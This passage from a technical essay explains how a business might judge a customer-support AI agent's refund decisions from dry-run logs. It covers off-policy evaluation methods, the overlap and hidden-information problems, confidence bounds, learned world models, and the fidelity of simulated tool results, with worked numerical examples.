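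This is a strong argument for dry runs. The model would have been useless in the clinic, and the researchers discovered this without exposing any patient to its mistakes. But the outcome still depended partly on the surgeons' decisions, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered, a correct prediction by the model would count as an error, so the trial partly measured agreement with surgeons. Hiding the predictions from the surgeons was also essential, since a high score might have persuaded them to operate, and the prediction would then have been counted as correct.

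*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. These overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC and precision. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what clinicians established on site, and those checks varied a lot in thoroughness. Researchers also gave relatively little attention to how people would use the tools. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's publication in *Nature Health*, adds that there are no formal guidelines for running silent trials. Even in a field where the outcome often becomes known anyway, many researchers don't report comparing it carefully with the model's output.

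A silent trial also can't show whether accurate predictions benefit patients. Kwong and colleagues hoped their model would spare infants some painful tests, but doctors don't see the predictions during a silent trial, so they can't cancel tests because of them. The researchers regard the silent trial as a step before a clinical trial. That later step is rare for medical AI. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

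A log is enough to grade a prediction that doesn't affect the outcome, provided the outcome is eventually observed. It is generally not enough to grade an intervention that would have changed the outcome, because the result depends on an action that was never taken.

Most actions by the shop's agent are interventions, but they rest on predictions that the shop can score separately. Before each refund, the agent could record whether it believes the lamp arrived broken and whether it believes the customer has an open claim with the card company. Both facts were settled before the refund, so the agent's decision can't change them, and the shop can check the beliefs when the lamp comes back or the card company writes. This would test how well the agent understood the case, but not how the refund affected the customer.

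### Which entries a reviewer can grade

A reviewer can grade an entry well when the correct answer is already in a record or a written rule. The simplest check is format, such as whether a refund call contains a valid order number and a currency code. Checking the target is nearly as easy, since the order should belong to the customer who complained and the email should go to that customer's address. The reviewer can also check an amount if the policy fixes it. For example, if a customer paid $60 for a broken item and the policy is to refund the price paid, a $90 refund is wrong regardless of what would have happened afterward.

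*DelegationBench* grades the details of tool calls in this way, by exact match, but only on the 29 scenarios where the text determines every value. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public services, describes an institution that chose between models by checking their work against its records. The institution counted invalid actions and files that contradicted the records as failures, and gave no credit for the volume of documents. The main near-term risk in the study was that agents left work undone or wrote documents that contradicted the records.

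These checks are better at proving an action wrong than at proving it right. A refund to the wrong customer is a failure whatever its outcome would have been. But a refund with the right number, name and amount may still be a mistake, because the customer may have already recovered the money.

Grading is much harder when the value of an action depends on how someone responds. The shop can't tell from a log whether a $20 credit would have kept an angry customer, whether an apology would have calmed them or provoked a complaint to the regulator, or whether a suspicious claimant would have given up after a refusal. It also can't grade a lenient habit that does harm only once customers learn to exploit it. For such actions, a reviewer's "pass" is a forecast of what people would have done, and the shop can't check it from a dry run.

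## Borrowing outcomes from actions that did run

A dry-run log has no outcome for the refund the agent intended, but staff have issued plenty of refunds on other tickets, and those have outcomes. Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods that estimate how well one policy would do from outcomes that another policy produced. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which an agent or a person chooses an action given what they have seen so far. The shop needs the dry-run log for the agent's choices and a log of actions that staff or an older agent carried out for the outcomes.

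*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines two such logs at Meta to compare new versions of a system that ranks adverts. Each new version runs in shadow mode, which records the adverts it would have picked. The production log records whether people clicked on the adverts they saw.

### One decision

Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 tickets needs one decision, either to refund or to decline. Staff refund 80% of tickets, and 90% of those end well. They decline the other 20%, and 60% of those end well. The agent would refund half of all tickets and decline the rest. In the easiest case, neither the staff's choice nor the agent's depends on anything about the ticket that affects its outcome. The agent's true success rate would then be halfway between 90% and 60%, or 75%.

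The simplest method is the matching estimator, also called replay. It keeps the tickets on which the agent's choice *a*′ equals the staff's choice *a*, and averages their outcomes *y*, where 1 is good and 0 is bad:

V(match) = Σ 1[*a*′ᵢ = *a*ᵢ] *y*ᵢ / Σ 1[*a*′ᵢ = *a*ᵢ]

The agent and the staff would agree on about 400 refunds and 100 declines. Of these 500 tickets, 360 + 60 = 420 ended well, which gives 84%. This figure is wrong by nine points and equals the staff's own success rate. Staff make four refunds for every decline, so the matched tickets contain the staff's mix of actions instead of the agent's. Matching works if whoever produced the outcomes chose each action equally often and at random, which staff don't.

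Importance sampling corrects the mix. It keeps every ticket and multiplies its outcome by an importance weight, the agent's probability of the recorded action divided by the staff's probability of it, given what was known about the ticket, *x*:

V(IS) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = π(agent)(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π(staff)(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

A refund gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a decline gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 720 good refunds contribute 450 and the 120 good declines contribute 300, so the estimate is 750/1,000, or 75%.

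The price is precision, because half the answer now rests on 200 declines. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

For the shop this is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 tickets give roughly as much information as 640 that the agent had handled itself. An agent that refunded 90% of tickets would be closer to the staff's refund rate, and its effective sample would be 941.

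The effective sample is 640 only if the shop knows the agent's probability of refunding each ticket. If the agent ran once per ticket and the shop treated that one choice as certain, the weights would be 1.25 for a matching refund, 5 for a matching decline and 0 for every disagreement. The effective sample would then be only 320. Repeating each ticket in the dry run brings it back to 640 if the agent's choices vary from run to run.

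The doubly robust estimator adds a model, *r̂*(*x*, *a*), that predicts the outcome of any action on any ticket. It starts from the model's prediction for the agent and corrects it with the model's errors on the recorded actions:

V(DR) = (1/*n*) Σ [ Σₐ π(agent)(*a* | *x*ᵢ) *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *a*) + *w*ᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)) ]

Suppose the agent issues refunds half the time and declines the other half, and the model predicts that 95% of refunds and 50% of declines end well. The model alone would give the agent a success rate of 72.5%. But its predictions are five points too high for refunds and ten too low for declines, so the correction is −2.5 + 5 = +2.5 points, which brings the estimate back to 75%. The method gets its name because it needs only the model or the weights to be correct. If the model is correct, its errors average zero and the weights hardly matter. Otherwise, correct weights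 allow the correction to remove the model's bias.

Malmir and colleagues checked these methods on live traffic. Six rankers each served a share of it, so their true click rates were known. Estimates from a model alone were off by 12 to 14% on average, and doubly robust estimates by about 2%. Picking the best of the five new rankers was harder, and the most successful method did so in 44% of repeated samples, against 20% for guessing. By one method's estimates, the top two candidates differed by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 samples. They conclude that these candidates should go to a live test.

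### Probabilities and hidden information

Importance sampling needs both probabilities. An operator with access to the agent's underlying model can read the agent's probability from it. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) feeds recorded histories to each agent's model and reads the probability it assigns to the recorded next action, without running any environment. This gives the probability of one exact wording, though, and an agent can write the same refund call in several ways. An operator without access to the model can estimate the probability by repeating the dry run and counting how often the agent chooses the action.

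Nobody records the probability that a member of staff would refund a given ticket, so the shop has to estimate it, for example from the share of similar tickets that staff refunded. Weighting by these estimates can be more accurate than weighting by the true probabilities. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) shows that, with few possible actions, weighting by the observed shares gives an error within a constant factor of the best achievable, while weighting by the true probabilities can do arbitrarily worse. By the paper's formulas, the standard error in the shop's example is about 2.2 percentage points with true probabilities and 1.8 with observed shares. It would be 1.4 if the agent handled 1,000 tickets itself.

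Malmir and colleagues had no usable probabilities either, because several systems at Meta jointly decide which advert appears. They trained a classifier to predict whether a given pairing of user and advert came from the new ranker or the old system. If the classifier rates a pairing as three times as likely to come from the new ranker as from the old system, the weight is 3. The shop could do the same with refunds. The problem is easier with an older agent, because it can record its own probabilities as it works. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which restores saved tool states to compare a language agent's decisions, requires accurate records of those probabilities and an exact copy of the environment.

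A harder problem arises when staff used information that the log lacks. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover with either treatment, so someone who had only the treatments and outcomes would choose the worse treatment.

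The shop's 75% could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose staff speak to customers on the phone, form an impression of their honesty and don't record it. The figures below add up to exactly the same totals as before:

| Impression on the phone | Refunded by staff | Ended well | Declined by staff | Ended well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (800 tickets) | 750 | 705 | 50 | 15 |
| Suspicious (200 tickets) | 50 | 15 | 150 | 105 |
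| All | 800 | 720 | 200 | 120 |

An agent that refunds half the tickets in each group without hearing the calls would succeed on about 81% of its refunds and 38% of its declines. Its true success rate would be about 60%, but the estimate would still be 75%. If staff had recorded their impressions, the shop could calculate weights separately for the two groups and get the right answer, but with an effective sample of about 270. Staff rarely declined honest customers, so those 50 declines would each get a weight of 8.

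In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this problem for language models when users choose the model. They prove that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with a replay of each model on stored inputs, is enough to estimate how well each one would do. The large log of ordinary use is unnecessary for a valid comparison, though it can reduce the error. In their summarization benchmark, with 2,000 logged records, the log helped when there were 20 randomized outcomes. With 200 randomized outcomes, a method that ignored the log did slightly better than the methods that used it.

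The shop's dry run serves as the replay, but the shop still lacks a few hundred decisions made at random. The theorem also covers only single responses. Jin and Syrgkanis note that one of its assumptions generally fails in repeated or adaptive interactions, where a user's hidden circumstances can influence what the model writes next.

An older agent has an advantage over staff here because everything it saw was text that passed through the harness. The operator can store all of that text, whereas a staff member's choice may have depended on an unrecorded phone call.

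### An action that staff never take

Suppose the agent also chooses to delete customer accounts. It would do so on 10% of tickets, refund 45% and decline the other 45%. Staff never delete accounts. The importance weight for a deletion would be 0.1 divided by zero, but the software won't report an error, because the log contains no deletions to weight.

The methods still produce an estimate, but it rests on an unstated assumption about deletions, not on evidence about them. Plain importance sampling gives 67.5%, which amounts to assuming that every deletion ends badly. A common variant that divides by the sum of the weights gives 75%, which amounts to assuming that deletions turn out as well as the agent's other actions on average.

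The condition that fails here is overlap: every action the new agent might take must also have been taken, with some probability, by whoever produced the recorded outcomes. Li and colleagues prove that no estimator can get round it. If *B* is a set of actions, π(*B*) the agent's probability of taking one of them and *p* the probability that the log contains none, then for any estimator the worst-case mean squared error is at least

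¼ × *R*² × π(*B*)² × *p*

where *R* is the largest possible average outcome. The reason is simple. Two worlds that differ only in what deletions do would produce identical logs, so any method must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. With *R* = 1, π(*B*) = 0.1 and *p* = 1, the typical error in the worst case is at least five percentage points, however long the log. For the deletions themselves, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

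The shop can detect the gap from the weights, which should average about 1. Here they average 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the share of the agent's behaviour that the log doesn't cover. Bottou and colleagues turn this into a range by discarding records with extreme weights, then adding the best and worst outcomes that the uncovered share could have. The shop's range would be 67.5% to 77.5%, before allowing for chance. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from the sampling error because a longer log of the same kind reduces only the sampling error, and closing the gap requires a log of different actions.

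A single staff deletion would restore some overlap but would hardly help. If staff deleted an account in only one of 1,000 tickets, that ticket would get a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 89, so the estimate would depend largely on whether that one customer was happy.

Malmir and colleagues call the share of a candidate's choices that the old system rarely or never made its "cold-start mass". With unlimited data and a good enough model, it is the only error left in their bound. Their resulting rule is to trust the offline comparison if twice the largest cold-start mass among the candidates is below the acceptable loss, and otherwise to run a live test. With 10% deletions, the rule allows an offline choice only if the shop could accept losing 20 percentage points of success. They haven't yet tested how well the rule works in live operation.

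### Deliberate randomness at Bing

The most reliable way to get overlap and known probabilities is to have the existing system make some of its choices at random. Bottou and colleagues did this on Microsoft's search engine Bing. An advert needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results instead of at the side. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 95% of the time. The experiment covered 22 million pages over five weeks.

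The researchers had designed the randomness, so they knew the probability of every multiplier and could reweight the pages to forecast what would have happened with higher or lower reserves. At the same time, they lowered the reserves by about 18% on a second, equally large set of pages. The forecasts of adverts, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the results on that second set.

The forecasts were good because the change was well inside the range that the experiment had explored. The published spread of the multipliers implies an effective sample of about 14 million pages for an 18% reduction in the reserves, but only about 106,000 for halving them. Consistent with this, Bottou and colleagues found that the uncertainty due to missing exploration grew sharply outside the explored range. The randomness slightly increased the number of adverts per page, but the differences in clicks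 and revenue were not statistically significant.

The shop can use this idea when either of two actions would be acceptable, but it can't reasonably delete accounts at random. For a broken lamp, staff could choose at random between a refund and a replacement, and record the odds of each. This would also remove the problem of the phone calls, because the choice wouldn't depend on how honest a customer sounds.

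By design, the Bing experiment also couldn't show how people would react to months of seeing more adverts, because it assigned individual pages to the different reserves regardless of who was searching. A reweighted log of refunds likewise misses slow changes in customers' behaviour.

### From an estimate to a lower bound

When the shop is deciding whether to let the agent act, an estimate of 75% is less useful than a figure that the true rate very probably exceeds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) argues that a high predicted value is therefore not enough, and that the estimate should come with a lower bound that is correct with a chosen level of confidence.

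Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. Writing *R*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ for the weighted outcome of a ticket, *b* for its largest possible value and δ for the accepted chance of error, the margin around the estimate is

7*b* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1)) + (1/*n*) √[ ln(2/δ)/(*n* − 1) × Σᵢⱼ (*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)² ]

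For the shop, *b* is 2.5 and *n* is 1,000. With δ = 0.05, the first term is 2.2 points and the second is 5.9, so the lower bound is about 67%. A large weight loosens the bound by raising both *b* and the spread of the outcomes.

Jagerman and colleagues replace the current policy only when the new policy's lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. The staff's success rate is 84%, with an upper bound of about 88%, so the shop's agent is far from qualifying. Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, the rule avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% here. That guarantee applies to each check separately, so a shop that recalculated the bound every week and promoted the agent the first time it passed would run a higher risk of deploying a worse policy over a year.

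Exact bounds of this kind can require an impractical amount of data. Hanna and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap, which creates many new logs by sampling records from the original at random, with repetition, and recalculates the estimate for each. The fifth percentile of these estimates is an approximate 95% lower bound. According to earlier work they cite, such bounds can need about a tenth as much data as exact ones. Hanna and colleagues call them "semi-safe" because they are not guaranteed to hold for a finite log.

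Both kinds of bound account only for random variation. In the phone call example, the true rate of 60% is well below the lower bound of 67%. Resampling doesn't help with missing actions either, because samples drawn from a log with no deletions will never include one.

### Many steps

When an agent takes several actions in a task, the weight of the whole trajectory is the product of the weights at each step:

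*w*(trajectory) = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₜ

Suppose each of 20 steps has the same weights as the shop's single decision: 0.625 on 80% of occasions and 2.5 on the rest. The average squared weight, which determines the variance, is 1.5625 for one step and 1.5625²⁰, or about 7,500, for 20 independent steps. The expected effective sample from 1,000 trajectories is then 1,000/7,500, or about 0.13. To get back to an effective sample of 640, the shop would need about 4.8 million trajectories.

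The weights still average 1, but almost no trajectory has a weight near 1. The most common mix, 16 frequent steps and four rare ones, gets a weight of 0.02. A trajectory with 20 rare steps would get a weight of about 90 million. A log of 1,000 trajectories is very unlikely to contain any of those that matter most, so the estimate will usually be far too low and occasionally enormous.

Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents the explosion but biases the estimate. As Hanna and colleagues explain, with a single trajectory this method returns the old policy's result, and it moves towards the new policy's value only as data accumulate. If one trajectory has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that trajectory's result. For the shop, a poor agent can therefore look about as good as the staff. Another method weights each reward only by the steps before it, which helps when rewards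 arrive along the way, but the shop usually learns only at the end whether a ticket went well.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much more often the new policy would reach a given situation and take a given action there than the old policy did, which avoids multiplying probability ratios across steps. It gives confidence intervals without needing the old policy's action probabilities. However, it needs a description of situations rich enough to predict long-run results, which is hard to provide when every situation is a different conversation.

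The shop's effective sample may be larger than the arithmetic suggests, because most of the steps in a ticket are lookups. If a customer's satisfaction depends on what the shop finally does and not on how many records the agent opened, the shop can treat the lookups as part of the agent's decision process and weight only the writes. It would estimate how likely the agent is to refund a ticket by repeating the dry run and counting the refunds. The effective sample is then 640 with one write, and 262 with three independent writes that have the same spread. This doesn't work if a later write depends on the result of an earlier one, such as a store credit after a refused refund.

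### A learned world model

The problem is severe for real language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents on four text-based benchmarks covering question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. In each pair, one agent produced the log used to evaluate the other. The trajectory weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

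Their alternative, ADWM, uses the log to learn a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to an action. It works in a loop:

1. The world model represents the current observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers.
2. The agent under evaluation reads an adapted form of those numbers and chooses an action.
3. The world model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until it has the numbers for the next observation. It takes account of the action, and favours observations from which the agent's later actions would be likely.
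4. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the task has ended.

The estimate is the average predicted reward over many such runs, and the agent never acts in the real environment. Tool simulators built from language models, by contrast, write out each result word by word.

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues made five versions of an agent by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran each version in the real benchmark and compared the true ranking with the estimated one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

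| Method | Mean rank correlation over six comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Importance sampling divided by the sum of weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, which learns the long-run value of each action | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method, from a model of outcomes alone | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

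The classical methods failed even though those that needed the logging agent's probabilities had them. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the good scores in the second row to accidental ties, which arose because the weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

ADWM's 0.82 is encouraging but rests on little data. Five of the six comparisons have only five points each, and ordering five versions at random would give a correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time. The weakest comparison has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1.00. The sixth comparison pooled two agents for ten points and scored 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00. Most of the test also consists of recognizing that an agent gets worse as more of its actions become random, and telling two competent agents apart is probably much harder.

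Liu and colleagues point out that a ranking doesn't show whether the predicted values are right. An estimator that scored three agents at 20%, 30% and 40% would have a perfect rank correlation if their true rates were 90%, 95% and 99%. The shop could use such a method to choose between three versions of a prompt, but not to decide whether the best one is reliable enough for real refunds. The world model also has to generate a result without a logged example when the agent takes an action that never occurs in the log, so it doesn't solve the problem of account deletions.

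### Reweighting by meaning

Two agents can do much the same thing with almost no word-for-word overlap. If one writes "We're sorry your lamp arrived broken" and the other writes "Apologies for the damaged lamp", the likelihood ratio between them may be extreme, even though customers would hardly notice the difference.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, therefore compare meanings. Their method estimates the quality of a new language model's answers from human ratings of an older model's answers. It turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. It then finds weights for the old answers that make them resemble the new ones as closely as possible, in the sense of the least total distance needed to move one set onto the other. This is known as optimal transport. An automated judge scores all the new answers, and the weighted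 human ratings correct the judge:

V(OTROPE) = average judge's score on new answers + Σ *w*ᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge's scoreᵢ)

The form is that of the doubly robust estimator, with closeness of meaning in place of the ratio of probabilities. (Without the reweighting, this would be prediction-powered inference, which assumes that both sets of answers come from the same source.)

On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the method estimated GPT-4's win rate with a mean error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for importance sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 1.0, 6.5 and 27.2. The results were weaker on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, the method's error was 10.3 points against 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator, and there was more variation between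 repetitions. The comparison methods also had to estimate their probability ratios with a classifier because the models' own probabilities weren't available.

The guarantee assumes smoothness, meaning that answers with nearby embeddings have similar judging errors. Tool calls can easily violate this assumption. A $60 refund and a $6,000 refund differ by two zeros, and a command to delete a customer's test account can look almost the same as one to delete the next account in the database. In each pair, the first call is routine and the second causes a serious loss. If the log contains hundreds of good $60 refunds, a method based on closeness might count them as evidence that a $6,000 refund is also good. Liu and colleagues describe a related problem, that two observations differing only by a negation can be close in a standard embedding but lead to entirely different results. They therefore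 train their own representation on the environment's responses.

The method requires only the judge's error to vary smoothly, not the harm itself. If the judge reliably rejects a $6,000 refund for a $60 lamp, its error is small in both cases and the assumption may hold. The shop can come closer to meeting the assumption by checking order numbers, recipients and amounts by rule, and comparing only calls to the same tool with amounts in the same range. It can then use embeddings where wording matters, such as in the apology email. Xiang and colleagues developed the method for single answers and leave multi-turn interactions to future work.

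### Permissions that such estimates can inform

These methods suit actions that staff often take but sometimes decline in similar cases, and whose results depend on one decision. Refunds of ordinary amounts fit well. The choice between a refund and a replacement, or the decision to pass a ticket to a specialist, might also fit. If a task involves many writes that depend on one another, the estimates can at best help the shop choose which version of the agent to test next. The log of executed actions contains no comparable outcomes for deletions, or for refunds larger than any that staff have issued.

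The shop can also limit the agent to actions for which it has enough evidence. It could let the agent carry out an action only where staff have taken the same action on at least 10% of similar tickets, and send everything else, such as a $6,000 refund or a deletion, to staff. No weight could then exceed 10, and the estimate would describe the restricted agent that the shop intends to run.

Hidden information remains the main danger, and neither the effective sample size nor the lower bound can detect it. If the shop has two support teams with different habits, it can run a partial check by using the first team's log to estimate the second team's success rate, then comparing the estimate with the real rate, much as Bottou and colleagues did with their second set of pages. If the estimate is 75% and the real rate is 60%, the shop shouldn't trust the same log to forecast the agent's success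 rate. An accurate estimate would be weaker evidence in the log's favor, because both teams speak to customers on the phone and the agent doesn't.

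## Simulated results and the steps that depend on them

The third premise is that an agent's actions after a simulated result indicate its reliability as well as its actions after a real one would have. The agent works from real information until the first blocked call, but any step after that may depend on a result the intercepting layer made up.

Suppose the lamp's buyer received $20 back because the delivery was late. Staff issued that refund on the payment company's website, so the shop's order record doesn't show it. The agent looks up the order, sees a payment of $60 and calls the refund tool for the full amount. The real payment system would refuse, because only $40 is left to refund. The agent might then refund $40, offer a $60 store credit instead, or pass the ticket to staff. The shop needs to know which of these the agent would do. Whether it can find out from its log depends on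 what the layer returns.

### What the agent sees after a blocked call

If the simulated result is always "ok", the log will not show the refusal or any other failure of the tool. A reviewer who checks the refund against the order record will mark it as correct.

The layer can catch some failures by checking each call before answering it. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated tool environment that tests every call against the tool's formal description. These tests caught all malformed arguments, such as text where a number belongs. A language model also checked for values of the right type but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol, and caught 63 to 71% of them. Neither check would stop the $60 refund, which is well formed and wrong only because of a payment the shop's records don't contain.

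A recorded result comes from the real tool, but it answers an earlier call. If an older agent handled this ticket and requested a $40 refund, the recording shows that the refund went through, and a new agent that requests $60 gets the same reply. Recordings are better suited to the mock replay in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, where the example agent investigates a database failure, mostly by reading, and the replay checks whether a new model draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. The paper describes a planned test on 50 incidents but has no results yet.

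Zhu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, encountered this limit with robots. They altered recorded commands, for example by swapping two axes, and trained a detector to identify commands that no longer matched the recorded movement. It detected 64% of the altered commands on one benchmark. When they replaced the recorded movement with a model's prediction of how the robot would have responded to the altered command, the detection rate fell to 24%, although results on another dataset were mixed.

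Agents leave a recorded path quickly. If an agent that is still on the path has a 95% chance of taking the recorded action at each step, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying on the path for a full 20-step run. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

An agent that takes a different action at one step may not return to its original course. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites, where it chose each action from a list. They then removed the action it had chosen and ran it again. The two runs made the same choice in only 28% of cases one step later, 22% two steps later and 27% three steps later. One step after the change, only about half of the words found on either run's page appeared on both. A stronger model might return to its original course more often. The comparison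 also lacks a control in which the model runs again with nothing removed, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

A layer can reuse more of a recording by matching calls instead of positions. If the agent looks up an order at step 5 and the recording has the same lookup at step 3, the recorded answer is still correct as long as nothing changed that order in between. Once the agent makes a write that isn't in the recording, the recorded answers may be out of date.

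A tool simulator can answer any call, but its answers have to be consistent. It might accept the $60 refund and, three calls later, return an order with nothing refunded. The layer can simulate fewer results by running the lookups for real. Zhang and colleagues did this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline support, because the simulator had no access to the databases of orders and flights. They ran the read-only tools (6 of 13 in retail and 6 of 12 in airline) on the benchmark's databases and simulated the writes.

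This creates a different contradiction, because a real lookup after a simulated refund returns the old record, which is why the agent refunded the lamp twice in the earlier example. The layer can correct for this by adding the agent's pending writes to the lookup's result. That takes simple arithmetic for an order's refunded total, but to correct a fraud score that the refund would have changed, the shop would have to reproduce the system that calculates the score.

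The most faithful option is a restorable copy, which is the real software running on copied data that the operator can reset to an earlier state. It gives the true result for whatever it contains. The copy rejects the $60 refund if the shop has copied the payment records, but accepts it if the shop has copied only its order database.

### How errors grow over a task

The fidelity gap is an agent's success rate on simulated results minus its success rate on real ones. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition from robotics. An operator who knows how much each simulated result can differ from the real one can bound the gap.

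Let *e* be the most by which the real and simulated probabilities of any set of results can differ, at any step and after any history. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. Assume that the agent reacts only to the results it receives, and that the verdict depends only on the record of the run. The argument has four steps:

1. After the same history, we can pair the real tool with the simulated one so that they return the same result with probability at least 1 − *e*.
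2. When the results are the same, the agent sees the same text in both runs, so we can also pair its next choices so that they are the same.
3. The two runs therefore stay identical through *T* results with probability at least (1 − *e*)ᵀ.
4. Identical runs get the same verdict, so the two success rates can differ only through runs that separate.

This gives

|fidelity gap| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ

With *T* = 20, the limit is 18 percentage points when *e* = 1% and 64 points when *e* = 5%. A limit of 64 points is so large that the simulation guarantees almost nothing.

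Suppose the real tools reject 1% of calls, the simulator never rejects any, and the agent ruins the ticket whenever a call is rejected. Its success rate over 20 calls is then 100% in the simulation and 82% in reality.

For most agents, though, the bound is far too pessimistic. *T* counts only the simulated results, so if 18 of the 20 calls are real lookups, the limit falls from 18 points to 2. The agent may also recover from most differences between simulated and real results. If only one difference in ten affects the verdict, the limit for 20 simulated results is again about 2 points. Many differences are also harmless. A simulator that invents a refund number will almost never produce the real one, so comparing the exact text puts *e* close to 1 and makes the bound useless. It makes more sense to count two results as the same when they would lead to the same later actions and the same verdict.

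Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a simulator wrongly refuses five of 1,000 refunds and wrongly accepts five others, ten log entries are misleading, but the success rate may be about right.

Simulated tools tend to fail too rarely, so the errors they introduce share a direction and don't cancel. Liu and colleagues point out that agents trained in idealized conditions expect every call to succeed immediately, while real tools time out or return only part of the data. Suppose the shop's payment system times out on 2% of writes, although the refund sometimes goes through anyway. After half of these timeouts, the agent repeats the call without checking. With three writes per ticket, it makes this mistake on about 3% of tickets, but a dry run without timeouts will show a rate of zero.

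The shop can measure this by causing failures on purpose, as Liu and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. If the layer returns a timeout on 300 calls and the agent mishandles 150 of them, the mishandling rate is 50%. The shop can multiply that rate by the 2% of real writes that time out, a figure it can find in its payment records. It should copy the real system's error messages exactly, since an agent might respond differently to an unfamiliar one.

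### Tests of single results

The simplest fidelity test sends the same call to the real tool and the simulator and compares the replies. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. They took 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded and half failed, and reconstructed the state of the account before each one so that a simulator wouldn't fail merely because a calendar or a colleague was missing from its data.

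They compared two simulators, both programs written by a language model. The model wrote one from the tools' documentation alone, and the other from the documentation plus the real service's responses to many calls, including deliberately invalid ones. The simulator built from documentation alone correctly predicted whether a call would succeed on the real service in 58% of cases, barely better than chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The simulator built with observed responses matched the real service in 94% of cases, wrongly rejecting two valid calls and accepting one invalid call.

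With only 50 calls, the 95% interval for that second figure runs from 84% to 98%, and the test contains far more failures than ordinary work does. But the difference between the simulators is large, and the lesson for the shop is that documentation leaves out many of the reasons a real system refuses a call. The shop would do better to open a test account with the payment company and record what happens when it sends refunds that are too large, duplicated or late.

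A model simulating a tool call can give the correct reply but get the resulting state wrong. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvSimBench* on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. They gave seven language models the tool's program code and the full state before each call, and asked for the reply and every change to the stored data. They then ran the code to get the right answers.

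When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they were right in only 10 to 23% of cases. Their accuracy was 36 to 72% on calls that made one change and at most 4% on calls that made five. The models predicted replies much more accurately than states. GLM-5, for example, gave exactly the right reply to 82% of the state-changing calls but the right state for only 21%. When four of the models got the state wrong on calls with at least three changes, their reply was still correct 50 to 64% of the time.

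A simulated refund could produce a normal confirmation but leave the shop's records of the order, the stock count or the customer's yearly compensation total wrong. The error stays hidden until the agent reads one of those records several steps later. A reviewer who samples individual replies will probably miss such errors, so the shop should also check whether later lookups agree with earlier writes.

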